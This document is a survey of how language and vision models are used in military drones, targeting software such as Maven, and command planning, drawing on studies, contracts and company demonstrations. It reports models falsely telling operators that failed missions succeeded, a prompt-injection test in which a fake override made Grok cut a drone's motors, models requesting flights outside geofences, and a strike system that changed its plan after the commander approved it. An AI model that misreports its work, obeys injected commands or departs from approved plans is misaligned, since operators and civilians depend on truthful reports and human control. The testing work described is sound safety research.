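# Large Language and Vision Models in Military Drones, Intelligence and Command Software: What Has Been Disclosed Since 2023

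## What foundation models are and where armed forces have put them

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on very broad data (web text, books, code, pictures) and other people then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT runs on one. Since 2023, armed forces and defense companies have been putting these models into drones, the software intelligence analysts use to sort sensor data, and the systems commanders use to plan and direct operations. The United States has disclosed the most. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) also mentions British trials and Chinese plans, but takes its list of contracts from American records because they are the fullest.

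Officials and companies also use "AI" for an older, much more limited kind of software, and many "AI drones" contain no foundation model. Steckler (2026) draws on interviews and service as an Army aviation officer in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, and concludes that the US military's AI still consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data. So the first thing to establish about any military AI system is which technology it contains.

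### A fixed list against an open question

The older kind is the narrow vision model, which recognizes only the classes of objects on a fixed list. Project Maven, which brought this technology into American operations, began with 38 classes, according to its chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* (2017). People label every example of each class in stored footage, and developers adjust the network until its output matches the labels. On new video, the finished network gives only a position, a class from the list and a score for each object it detects. If an object isn't in any listed class, the network either reports nothing or reports the class that the pixels most resemble. To add a class, people have to collect and label new images, retrain the network and send it out again.

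A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that reads and writes text. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, then to follow instructions. The user types in the task, so the same model can summarize a patrol report and then draft an order. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen compare language models with computer-vision systems in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They write that computer-vision systems often learn one job from specialized data, while language models get their general-purpose abilities from data from many fields.

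Large language models have two close relatives. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so an operator could ask whether the tank in a picture has already burned out. Steckler lists this among the judgments an autonomous drone would need to make, along with telling fighters from civilians and friend from foe. A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs movements for a machine. The word "agent" describes a way of using a model to pursue a goal over several steps, using tools and its own earlier results.

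Foundation models might help in war mainly because war is full of situations nobody planned for. Soldiers cope with surprises fairly well. A sentry who has never seen a man creep forward inside a cardboard box will still find a moving box suspicious. Machines that follow a fixed procedure tend to fail in such cases, and US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Steckler, who retells the story, adds more deliberate tricks from the war in Ukraine, where both sides set out inflatable and plywood weapons, dig fake bunkers and wear cloaks that hide body heat. A narrow model can learn to handle any one of these tricks after the fact, if someone labels enough pictures. The hope is that foundation models have already learned enough about camouflage, decoys, weather, tactics and common sense in training to respond sensibly to situations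 nobody prepared them for.

That hope is reasonable, but broad training data doesn't guarantee it will be met. Web text and stock photographs probably contain very little that resembles a smoky thermal image from a small drone flying low over a trench. Steckler says the self-driving car company Waymo has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and nothing of that size exists for unfamiliar battlefields. Even with that data, Waymo's cars need remote staff to advise them in difficult spots.

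A detector that has no class for an object may miss it or mislabel it, while a language model can produce a fluent, detailed and false answer, which developers call a hallucination. An operator who gets a confident wrong answer may have less warning than one who gets no answer. The *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from the US defense department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, lists hallucinations first among the technology's weaknesses at the time, followed by poor explainability, security vulnerabilities and limited techniques for testing. It also notes that the strengths and weaknesses were changing rapidly, and models have improved a great deal since.

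### Vehicles, intelligence analysis and command software

Foundation models have made the least headway on vehicles. Steckler found in August 2026 that systems combining images with language-based reasoning remained largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. Drones have to carry their own computers, and reasoning models on that hardware take far longer to produce an output than combat allows. One way around the problem is to use the model for something other than flying the drone. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, describes a $100 million Pentagon contest, launched in January 2026, for software that directs drone swarms on a commander's orders. Software that turns a person's order into tasks for several vehicles or programs is called an orchestrator. In one successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, the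 stated role of the foundation model, made by OpenAI, is to translate voice commands into machine-readable instructions.

In intelligence analysis, language models mostly work on top of older software. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite and aerial imagery, described the arrangement to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose account CSIS summarizes. Narrow vision models produce thousands of detections. A language model then finds patterns in them over time and helps analysts interpret what an adversary intends. If a vision model labels a plywood launcher as real, the language model will treat it as real, and its general knowledge won't correct the mistake unless the model also receives the image or a contradicting report.

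The remaining place is staff and command software. Command and control means directing forces by gathering information, deciding, giving orders and following up. Here a language model can summarize reports, answer questions about documents, draft orders or propose courses of action, which are alternative plans for a task offered to a commander. Drinkall distinguishes tools that gather and display battlefield data, which give a commander a clearer view of the battlefield, from tools that suggest what to do, which shape the options the commander chooses from. Thunderforge, a planning project, is in the second group. The Pentagon awarded it in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, for first use in the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

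### From Project Maven to the Super Intelligence Office

Project Maven began on April 26, 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Analysts had far more drone video than they could watch, and Work wanted software that would detect and classify objects in it and raise alerts, first for the campaign against the Islamic State. He asked the team to add new algorithms to existing programs in 90-day sprints. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team started with six members. Cukor hoped the software would let an analyst do two or perhaps three times as much work, and told an audience that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". The software used narrow computer vision. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after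 its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

The name "Maven" now covers two things that press reports tend to conflate. One is the government program, which includes the vision models that recognize targets. The other is Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software, which grew out of that program. The software combines many sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents, on one map, where a user can pick a detected target, compare the aircraft that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. CSIS reports that by 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Palantir lists computer-vision detections and generative AI as separate baseline capabilities of the system, so a reader can't tell from a statement that "Maven" found or struck something whether a foundation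 model was involved.

Money followed. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, as DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) recounts. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all its services.)

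On August 10, 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release, the deputy secretary of defense announced Task Force Lima in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The task force was to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI across the department. In December 2024 it reported widespread opportunities, but also too little computing power and pilot projects that were hard to scale up. It recommended that it be dissolved and that other offices take over its work. That month the Pentagon set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which Toh and Ayoub describe as having a more active role in getting models into weapons development, command and control, intelligence and administration.

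It is unclear exactly when a language model first entered Maven Smart System. Of the eight American initiatives Drinkall lists, six are explicit about using a language model. Drinkall marks its use as inferred in the other two, one of which is the May 2024 Maven contract. In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to classified networks through Palantir's software. Official confirmation came on July 14, 2025, when CDAO (2025) mentioned that Maven Smart System already had generative models embedded in it. The announcement was mainly about contracts awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop agents for a variety of missions. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, which does not show what the Pentagon actually spent. CSIS identifies Claude as the model behind Maven's language features up to the spring of 2026, by which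 time the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over contract terms.

On January 9, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Department of War (2026) to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memorandum launched seven projects with monthly progress reports. One of them, Swarm Forge, is for new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, is for agents that support decisions from campaign planning to strikes. A third, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also listed test and evaluation, the formal process of gathering evidence that a system works, among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". About a year earlier, Task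 Force Lima had reported that techniques for testing these models were limited and had recommended putting test teams inside the pilot projects.

In March 2026 Hegseth's deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven Smart System become a program of record, with its own line in the defense budget, by the end of September. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, which a senior official linked to the war with Iran (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). On November 13 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, still in charge of supporting Maven Smart System (Newsroom America 2026, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*). The new name describes no new technology,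 and some experts call it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Its vagueness also makes it harder for outsiders to work out which model a system contains.

### Four settings and three questions

User numbers and contract ceilings show that the software has spread, but not whether it handles unexpected situations. Evidence on that comes from four quite different settings.

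The least demanding test is a scripted demonstration, in which the developer picks the scenario, the data and often the take that the public sees. Palantir's 2023 video of an analyst questioning an AI assistant about enemy forces was scripted, and it showed features the company still planned to build. The next level is a scenario that the developers know beforehand, such as a contest with published tasks or an exercise on a familiar range. The system has to perform, but its makers can tune it to the occasion. A scenario withheld from the developers is much more informative, because it exposes the system to weather, jamming, deception and tasks that they neither chose nor knew about. The Marines' cardboard boxes are an example of what turns up only when someone other than the developer sets the problem.

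Real operations are the last of the four. They provide the best evidence in one respect, because the enemy has every reason to do something new. But it is hard to tell how much the model helped, since nobody runs the same strike twice, once with the model and once without. The people who could check what was in the building may never get there, and secrecy covers the failures along with everything else. A well-run test with a withheld scenario can teach more than a year of combat reports.

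The strength of a reported result depends partly on who measured it, since vendors have products to sell and program offices have budgets to defend. Hegseth's strategy called for measures of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact". Only mission impact could show whether a tool works, and the office that promotes the tools was given the job of defining it. Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon always has the data for independent checks, since many of the systems are proprietary.

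A single successful demonstration shows little more than that a task is possible, so the number of trials matters. If trials were independent and alike, a drone that fails to find its target one time in four would still succeed ten times out of ten about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). Ruling out a failure rate above 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about 300 trials without a failure.

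It also matters whether anyone reported the failures, because a success rate can't be calculated without counting them, and their pattern is often more important than the rate. For example, a system that misses one vehicle in ten at random is very different from one that misses every vehicle under a net.

Evidence from real military use can be harder to check than evidence from simulations. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. That figure describes actual targeting work, but it comes from inside the program, with no count of cases and no error rate, and it measures only speed, which can rise while accuracy falls. Drinkall tested three publicly available models in 90 simulated crises and published how often each selected civilian targets. Outsiders can check and repeat that work, but the crises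 existed only as text, and the models were not the versions that armed forces adapt for their own use.

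## How a language or vision model is connected to drones and command software

A language model outputs only text, so other software has to turn that text into something a machine can execute or a person can act on. Engineers connect models to drones and command software in three main ways. In an orchestrator, the model requests functions and ordinary programs carry them out. In command software, the model searches records and drafts documents for staff. A vision-language-action model outputs movements directly, without using a list of functions. The choice largely determines how much predictable code runs between the model and the aircraft, and what that code can check.

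### From a spoken order to a flight

The best-documented orchestrator is civilian. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, a program that lets commercial language models command small quadcopters. The two researchers, at the University of California, Irvine, tested it in more than 1,000 simulated flights and 27 scored trials on real aircraft, and they reported the failures in unusual detail.

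The military counterpart is the software the Pentagon asked for in its January 2026 swarm contest, run by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), its office in Silicon Valley. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives sample orders from the guidance to companies. One is for the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait unless a threat crosses a line on the map called Bravo.

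If an operator speaks that order into a headset, speech-recognition software first turns it into text. Breaking Defense expected this to be the hardest part of the project, because voice systems lag behind text systems and battlefields are loud. A misheard word spoils every later step, and a map check won't catch it if the wrong line is also a valid one. So it makes sense to show the operator the recognized text before the next step.

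The text then goes to the language model with a list of the functions it may request. DroneServer's list has 98 functions, such as taking off, flying to a coordinate and landing. It takes up about 22,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and the program sends it again with every request. The model can control the aircraft only by naming a function and filling in its values. In 14,769 calls during one simulated campaign, models four times requested a function that didn't exist, and the software rejected all four requests.

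The order about Line Bravo also contains a condition that something has to keep checking. A model could do this by repeatedly requesting reports, but not once jamming cuts the link. In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), the model instead writes a behavior tree, a branching plan of conditions and actions that robots can follow by themselves. A safety filter screens the order before the model receives it. After the model writes the tree, a parser, an ordinary program that reads the plan's structure, rejects it if it contains any action that isn't on an approved list.

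Next, ordinary code compares each request with fixed rules. DroneServer checks who is asking, what state the aircraft is in, whether altitude and speed are within bounds, and whether the destination lies inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. Ramos Silva and Burke tested the geofence by ordering the aircraft to fly 50 kilometers north, far outside it. The model refused in 48 of 110 trials and requested the flight in the other 62, and the code blocked all 62 requests. On long missions the server also monitors the battery without involving the model, sending the drone home at 25% and landing it at 10%.

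All this depends on the code being right. The software library that DroneServer uses reported a 77% charge as 77, although according to its documentation it should have reported 0.77, so a threshold written as 0.25 could never have triggered. On five occasions, confusion between ways of measuring altitude turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. The advantage of ordinary code is that once somebody finds a fault like this, a test can guard against its return.

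In principle, a person approves the plan after the checks. DroneServer required confirmation only for dangerous functions such as cutting the motors, and it exempted landing and returning home, where a delay could lead to the loss of the aircraft. But it sent the confirmation code back to the program that had made the request, so the model received it. In one set of trials, the prompt contained a fake override with orders to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 meters and erase the flight logs. DroneServer's software always rejected the climb. With its reasoning mode off, however, xAI's Grok 4.20 completed the confirmation procedure and cut the simulated motors in all ten of its trials. With reasoning on, it refused every time. Ramos Silva and Burke concluded that confirmation has to travel over a channel the model can't write to, which they haven't yet built.

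Jamming makes approval even harder. The contest guidance requires an orchestrator to work over an intermittent connection and to show operators the real state of communications, so that they don't think they still have control after losing it. A drone that can't reach its operator can do only what somebody approved beforehand, unless it acts without approval.

Once a command passes, a conventional autopilot carries it out. The autopilot runs on board and corrects the aircraft's balance hundreds of times a second without using the model or the network. If the model replies slowly, the drone therefore hovers rather than falls, and if the link drops, the autopilot waits or flies the drone home.

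The model then receives the drone's position, battery level and progress as text and can revise the plan. Many of DroneServer's failures happened at this point. In the largest group, 20 trials, the model issued the next command as soon as a movement function reported success, although that meant only that the autopilot had accepted the command, not that the drone had arrived. In all 20, the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded. Across the study, models reported 62 of 123 failed trials as successes. In 30 of those 62, they were repeating a false message from the researchers' own server software.

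Models also keep time badly. They have no clock and can wait only by making another call. When the prompt asked for a hover of about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 simulated flights hovered for within two seconds of that time. On a longer survey mission, three of nine trials passed with a model supervising. When the server tracked the mission instead, a drone following a scripted plan finished a 38-minute flight even though its controlling program lost contact for four minutes.

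The short missions went much better. On six ordinary tasks, eleven model configurations succeeded 76% to 100% of the time with one autopilot and 60% to 100% with another, and most were above 90%. Ramos Silva and Burke scored their own system, but they used flight records rather than the models' reports. They also tried a task that was new to the models, on real aircraft in a netted cage. The model had to roll an imaginary die, move one meter in the direction the die gave, and land. Models from five companies each succeeded on both aircraft, but getting those ten successes took twenty attempts, and the operator adjusted the instructions during the day. These flights are good evidence that the interface is general, but much weaker evidence of how reliable it would be outside a cage.

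The same division of labor works for several drones. In *SkySim* (2026), a language model calculates where each drone in a formation should go, and a separate controller prevents collisions. The model got every tested formation right in simulation, but it needed about 50 seconds to plan for 30 drones. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns one sentence, such as a request to check houses for a fire, into a search by several drones. The system reports where it found incidents and includes the supporting camera frames, so the operator can check the images instead of relying on the model's description.

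### Searching, calling tools and drafting

Command software uses the same loop of requests and replies, but most of the functions retrieve information. A staff officer might ask which bridges in a sector can carry tanks. The software finds relevant reports and copies passages from them into the model's input. The model may then request another search, a distance calculation or a map query before drafting an answer, an order or a set of courses of action. A person edits and approves the draft, and an ordinary messaging system sends it.

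Engineers can quite firmly restrict what the model reads and what it can do. They can give it read-only access, limit it to records the user is cleared to see, and leave out any function that transmits an order. Checking the quality of its output is harder. Code can verify that a coordinate lies inside a boundary, but no simple rule can verify that a summary includes everything important or that a proposed plan is good. Links from each sentence to its source report help a reader check the claims in a draft, but they don't show what the draft omits.

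Ramos Silva and Burke tested a model on a mission to find the nearest hospital through Google Maps, fly there and return. It succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. Some of the hospitals lay outside the geofence, and the server refused those coordinates whatever the model had concluded from its search, a safeguard that staff documents lack.

Retrieved material is also a risk, because text from an outside service can contain hidden instructions to the model. DroneServer treats such text only as data, which its designers say reduces the risk but does not guarantee safety. A military system that reads captured documents or intercepted messages faces the same risk, since the enemy may have written them.

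So this design depends heavily on the person who approves, and that person's time is limited. According to Steckler, the speed-up that the NGA official described took Maven to 5,000 targets a day. Spending five minutes on each would take about 417 hours of work a day, or 52 people on eight-hour shifts. However, the hardware requirements are easy to meet, because the model can run in a data center and a planner can usually wait a few seconds for a paragraph.

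### Models that output movement

A vision-language-action model replaces most of the orchestrator's steps with one network. In *VLA-AN* (2025) the idea comes down to a single equation:

a_t = π(L, I_t^rgb, I_t^depth)

Here a_t is the action at time t, L is the instruction in words, the two I terms are the current color and depth images, and π is the trained model. The equation has no term for a list of permitted functions or for an approval.

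*OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model of this kind. It has about one billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. About 0.8 billion belong to a small Qwen vision-language model, which takes in the current image, the instruction and a compressed record of the flight so far. The other 0.2 billion turn its output into 12 waypoints, each with a small movement in three dimensions and a stop signal. The model produces a new set ten times a second on a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer on the drone. A conventional flight controller follows each set while the model computes the next.

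Engineers can still limit such a model with code that refuses any waypoint that crosses a geofence, drops too low or demands too much speed. But a waypoint a few meters ahead doesn't show the drone's destination, as a requested coordinate would, so the code can't tell whether the drone is heading for the right building. A person can't approve ten plans a second either. In the OpenFlyV2 flights, an operator entered the instruction and nobody steered the drone afterwards. At most, then, a person is on the loop, watching and able to stop the flight, and jamming can prevent even that.

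The attraction is that the aircraft can keep responding to what its camera shows when the link is down. Academic groups have begun to test how well it does so.

### Flight tests on familiar and unfamiliar ground

Liu and colleagues trained their model entirely on simulated and rendered scenes, then tested it on 100 real flights at four sites, two of which had no counterpart in the training scenes. Each instruction named one or two landmarks, which the drone had to reach in order before stopping near the last one within a time limit. It succeeded on 48 flights (95% confidence interval about 38% to 58%), so the system can hardly be called dependable.

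The 48% figure combines familiar and unfamiliar sites, but the simulated tests measured them separately. A simulated flight counted as a success if it stopped within 25 meters of the goal. The model succeeded in 62.9% of 800 flights in familiar environments and 52.7% of 300 in unfamiliar ones. A version from earlier in training entered the goal area in 68% of simulated flights but stopped there in only 57%.

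Success rates were lower in other simulated tests in unfamiliar places. *AerialVLA* (2026) reports that a rival model, LongFly, succeeded in only 11% of flights over maps absent from its training, apparently because it relied on flight history and on features of particular maps. In *WorldFly* (2026), the best model succeeded in 31% of flights at unfamiliar intersections, 15 percentage points above the strongest competitor. The three sets of results can't be ranked because each group used its own maps, and WorldFly required flights to end within 12 meters of the target. Developers also tested their competitors' models themselves. Still, models that miss the target on half to nine-tenths of flights in unfamiliar places aren't close to replacing a pilot.

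Several papers include real flights as illustrations rather than measurements. *Fly as Instructed* (2026) presents six, in which a drone performs tasks such as landing on a blue box, circling a tree and avoiding a seated person. Even if all six attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%. *AutoFly* (2026) reports consistent performance in simulated and real outdoor settings after training on both simulated and real flights. Including real flights in training may prove to be the better approach, but real flight data is expensive to collect, and battlefield data is even harder to get.

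The models in these papers are foundation models, but they were tested in much easier conditions than combat. The OpenFlyV2 flights took place on university campuses and in a Shanghai park, with no opponent trying to jam the aircraft or hide the landmarks.

### What fits on a drone, and how fast it runs

A drone flying at 20 meters per second covers 40 meters during a two-second model response, so the answer is based on an image taken 40 meters back. An orchestrator can still handle many tasks with this delay, because the autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and the target is often a fixed point on a map. The delay is too long for a drone chasing a truck between trees. The drone could slow down or hover between answers, but Liu and colleagues point out that frequent pauses waste its agility.

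The table applies the same arithmetic to measured delays. The workstation timings come from *Fly as Instructed*, the onboard timing from Liu and colleagues, and the rest from Ramos Silva and Burke.

| Model and computer | Time per output | Distance flown at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlyV2, 1 billion parameters, on the drone | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| OpenVLA-UAV, 7.5 billion parameters, workstation | 0.21 s | 4 m |
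| Commercial language models reached over the internet (range of medians) | 0.65–3.05 s | 13–61 m |
| WorldVLN, 9.2 billion parameters, workstation | 6.2 s | 123 m |
| Small language models on a laptop (range of medians) | 14.5–35.3 s | 290–706 m |

Model size only partly explains the differences in running time. WorldVLN is about a fifth larger than OpenVLA-UAV, but its timing is 29 times as long because it includes generating video. The laptop models had no more than 8 billion parameters, but they had to process DroneServer's long list of functions.

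Memory sets a harder limit. The memory needed to store a model is its number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each. Developers often compress parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 35. The Jetson Orin NX has up to 16 gigabytes, which must also hold the operating system, the camera software and the model's working memory. The smaller model fits, but the larger one does not. Nvidia's biggest module of the same generation, the AGX Orin, has up to 64 gigabytes and could hold the larger model, but it is heavier, costs more and uses more power.

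A model that fits on a drone's computer may still be too slow. Chips designed for onboard use perform orders of magnitude fewer calculations than data-center chips, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Ramos Silva and Burke cite an onboard system with a 14-billion-parameter model that produced five or six tokens a second and drew up to 220 watts. At that rate a 30-token command takes five to six seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 meters per second travels 100 to 120 meters. Older, narrower software also performs worse on small devices. Steckler reports that the best object detectors on such devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

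The model can instead run on the ground, which avoids the drone's memory limit but makes the drone depend on a radio link. The drone in *WorldVLN* (2026) carried a 16-gigabyte Orin NX, but the model ran on a remote server, which received the camera images and sent back waypoints.

### GovAI's estimate

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in November 2026 by the AI policy research organization GovAI, applies this trade-off to war. Steckler is a scholar at GovAI, so this paper's agreement with Steckler's own shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

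Its central finding is that general-purpose AI still lacks the capability and speed to match human drone operators. Small, narrow models respond quickly but can't handle many of the complex tasks and decisions on a battlefield. Large models can make complex decisions that depend on context, but they haven't been shown to work reliably under variable conditions and are too slow for many fast drone tasks.

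The academic results mostly fit this picture, except that a small model can equal a big one on a short list of tasks that its developers chose and trained it for. After training on aerial scenes, the small vision-language model inside OpenFlyV2 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, on five tests of aerial perception. It located objects from a description in 67% of cases, against 62% for GPT-5.5. Both models were poor at judging distance, with average errors of 47 and 53 meters. Scores on single images were good, but the success rate in flight did not exceed 48%.

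GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's frontier systems will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years, assuming current hardware limits and trends in model efficiency hold. The estimate is based only on memory. To fly a drone well, the models would also have to become faster and better at drone tasks. Frontier models will improve in the meantime, so drones would probably still carry weaker models than those in data centers.

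Until then, GovAI expects armed forces to combine approaches. The most sophisticated autonomy would first run on computers off the drone and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones would have simpler autonomy. Militaries will likely field less reliable systems anyway, especially for non-lethal work and in places without civilians or friendly troops. The paper advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots and to develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh, realistic conditions.

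Access to the models may matter as much as the chips. Leading American companies keep their model weights (the stored parameters) private, so drone developers can't adapt those models to military data. The companies may also be unwilling to put weights on hardware in a combat zone, where an enemy could steal them. Models with downloadable weights avoid both problems, but GovAI judges that the best of them are Chinese, as is the Qwen model inside OpenFlyV2. GovAI suggests that American companies consider building models for limited hardware and giving vetted defense firms coding tools with fewer guardrails. It accepts that speeding up the development of autonomous drones raises valid safety concerns, and asks companies to weigh them against the risk that the US military will have to choose between Chinese models and worse American ones.

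## Company demonstrations and prize contests

GovAI's estimate concerns what will fit on most drones over the next few years. Companies have used videos, advertisements and flights in front of reporters to show what a few carefully prepared systems can do now. In January 2026 the Pentagon added a prize contest, which should be harder for companies to stage-manage because the Pentagon sets the tasks.

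### Chatbots that help plan a strike

Palantir made its April 2023 video to sell the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which lets an organization run language models on its own private network. The video follows an imaginary operator monitoring eastern Europe who receives an alert that enemy equipment is massing near friendly troops. As VICE's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* describes it, the operator uses a chat window to ask for more details, then a guess at which enemy unit this might be, then better pictures. A Reaper drone photographs a T-80 tank. The operator asks for ways to attack it, and the assistant suggests an F-16, long-range artillery or infantry with Javelin missiles. The options go up the chain of command, a commander chooses the infantry, and the software drafts a plan with a route to the tank.

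The foundation models in the video include FLAN-T5 XL, Dolly-v2-12b and a version of GPT-NeoX-20B, which are all open models from other developers and weak by today's standards. The chatbot gets its information about the battlefield from a separate object-detection model, which finds the tank in satellite images. Palantir's own contribution is the software around the models, which controls what each one can read and do and records the operator's actions.

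Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* pointed out that the operator does little more than approve the assistant's suggestions, and that Palantir didn't explain how it would stop the models from inventing facts. In the demonstration, the drone finds a tank at the location given in the alert, so viewers don't see how the assistant would handle a plywood decoy.

Scale AI's advertisement for Defense Llama got a closer check because it included an answer that experts could assess. Scale AI adapted Defense Llama from Meta's Llama 3.0 language model for US government users, after Meta opened the model to military work in November 2024. Scale AI said it had trained Defense Llama on material including military doctrine and the law of war, and that this made its answers accurate. An image on its website showed a user asking for JDAMs (kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones)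 that an F-35B could drop to demolish a reinforced concrete building with as little collateral damage as possible. The answer suggested three bombs, from 500 to 2,000 pounds.

The Intercept (2024) showed this answer to several people who know the work. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found that it gave the wrong warhead version for two of the bombs and implied that the United States has a 500-pound bunker buster, which it doesn't. But the experts objected even more to the question. The user had specified a JDAM and the destruction of the building, which ruled out the weapons that planners generally use to limit damage, and had described the building only as concrete. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that a targeting cell would laugh anyone who proposed using such a tool out of the room. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs Armament Research Services,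 worried more about users without targeting training, who would be less likely to question the wrong figures.

Scale AI replied that the image was a hypothetical example and that it was ridiculous to treat it as output from the deployed tool. The company then added a small caption, "for demo purposes only". It has a point, since the experts assessed an advertisement and never used the product. A DefenseScoop reporter who saw a private demonstration of the same scenario described a long answer that raised several factors to consider. But if the image doesn't represent the product, it can't support the claim of accuracy either. The episode does show that a company selling a military assistant published wrong bomb data, apparently without noticing, and a hurried staff officer could easily miss such errors too.

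Llama 3.0 is an old model, and a current one would probably answer the question about bombs correctly, but it would be more interesting to know whether it would reject the question as posed.

### Flights and a live strike

On September 10, 2024, the defense company Anduril flew reporters to its test range in west Texas to watch four small jet drones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek*, one engineer ran the entire demonstration by voice and keyboard. The drones took off one by one, flew in formation and began a patrol. Anduril's staff told the reporters that an enemy aircraft, which existed only in the software, was approaching. The system played a spoken request for permission to intercept it, and later another for permission to engage. The engineer granted both in a few words, and one drone fired a simulated missile.

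Neither that account nor Axios' *In remote Texas, Anduril probes future of drone warfare* (2024) mentions a language model. Anduril described software that converts speech to text and text to speech. Before the flight, planners draw a boundary, choose the points at which the drones must request permission, and pick from a menu of prebuilt maneuvers. Short code words that military pilots also use then trigger the maneuvers. *Wired* reported in 2025 on an Anduril flight test that did use a language model, but a spectator might struggle to tell the two kinds of system apart. A demonstration shows what a language model adds only if the operator gives an order that is not on the menu.

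Axios wrote that the routes were not planned, while the magazine's reporter thought it impossible to know how much of the event Anduril had programmed. Both could be right, because drones can choose their own paths through a sequence of events that people have fixed in advance. The two reporters agreed that nobody jammed the drones or confused them with several plausible targets, and that Anduril simulated the sophisticated sensors a real combat drone would carry. Diem Salmon, an Anduril vice president, acknowledged to the reporters that "perfect GPS and perfect comms is not reality."

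In February 2026 Scout AI, a California startup founded in 2024, demonstrated a strike with real explosives. Its foundation model is called Fury, which is also the name of a combat drone that Anduril was developing. TechSpot, drawing on a report in *Wired*, describes three layers of software. After a person entered an order, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on the drones. Those models sent commands to the software that drove and flew the machines. The ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck.

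Foundation models were therefore central to this demonstration, and some of them ran on board. A compressed model of 10 billion parameters takes up about 5 gigabytes, so it would fit on a good drone computer. Running it fast enough is harder, and Scout AI published no response times.

Descriptions of the human role vary. Scout AI (2026) wrote in its press release that Fury submits its plan to the commander for approval and keeps a human "in the loop for supervision". TechSpot reported that the system carried out the kill sequence without real-time human intervention, and Intelligence Community News, covering the company's fundraising, called the mission "fully autonomous". These descriptions can all be true, because a person approved the plan at the start and was at most on the loop when the drone struck. By Scout AI's own account, however, Fury adjusts the plan as the situation changes.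 When one drone identified the truck, Fury redirected the other vehicles and worked out the next steps by itself, so the plan it carried out was not necessarily the one the commander had approved.

Scout AI also stressed that it used no scripted control, computer-generated images or manual operation. However, the company chose the ground, the day and the truck. One of its sample orders gives a truck's color and its distance and direction from an airfield, which is much of the information needed to identify the target. Scout AI says that the orchestrator can run mixed fleets by reading each vehicle's documentation, and that it works with degraded communications. Giving it a vehicle it had never controlled would be a good test of the first claim, and jamming its communications would be a good test of the second.

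The company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before deployment. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, told *Wired* that the United States has to pursue such uses of AI to stay competitive, but that it is hard to verify that the models are reliable and secure.

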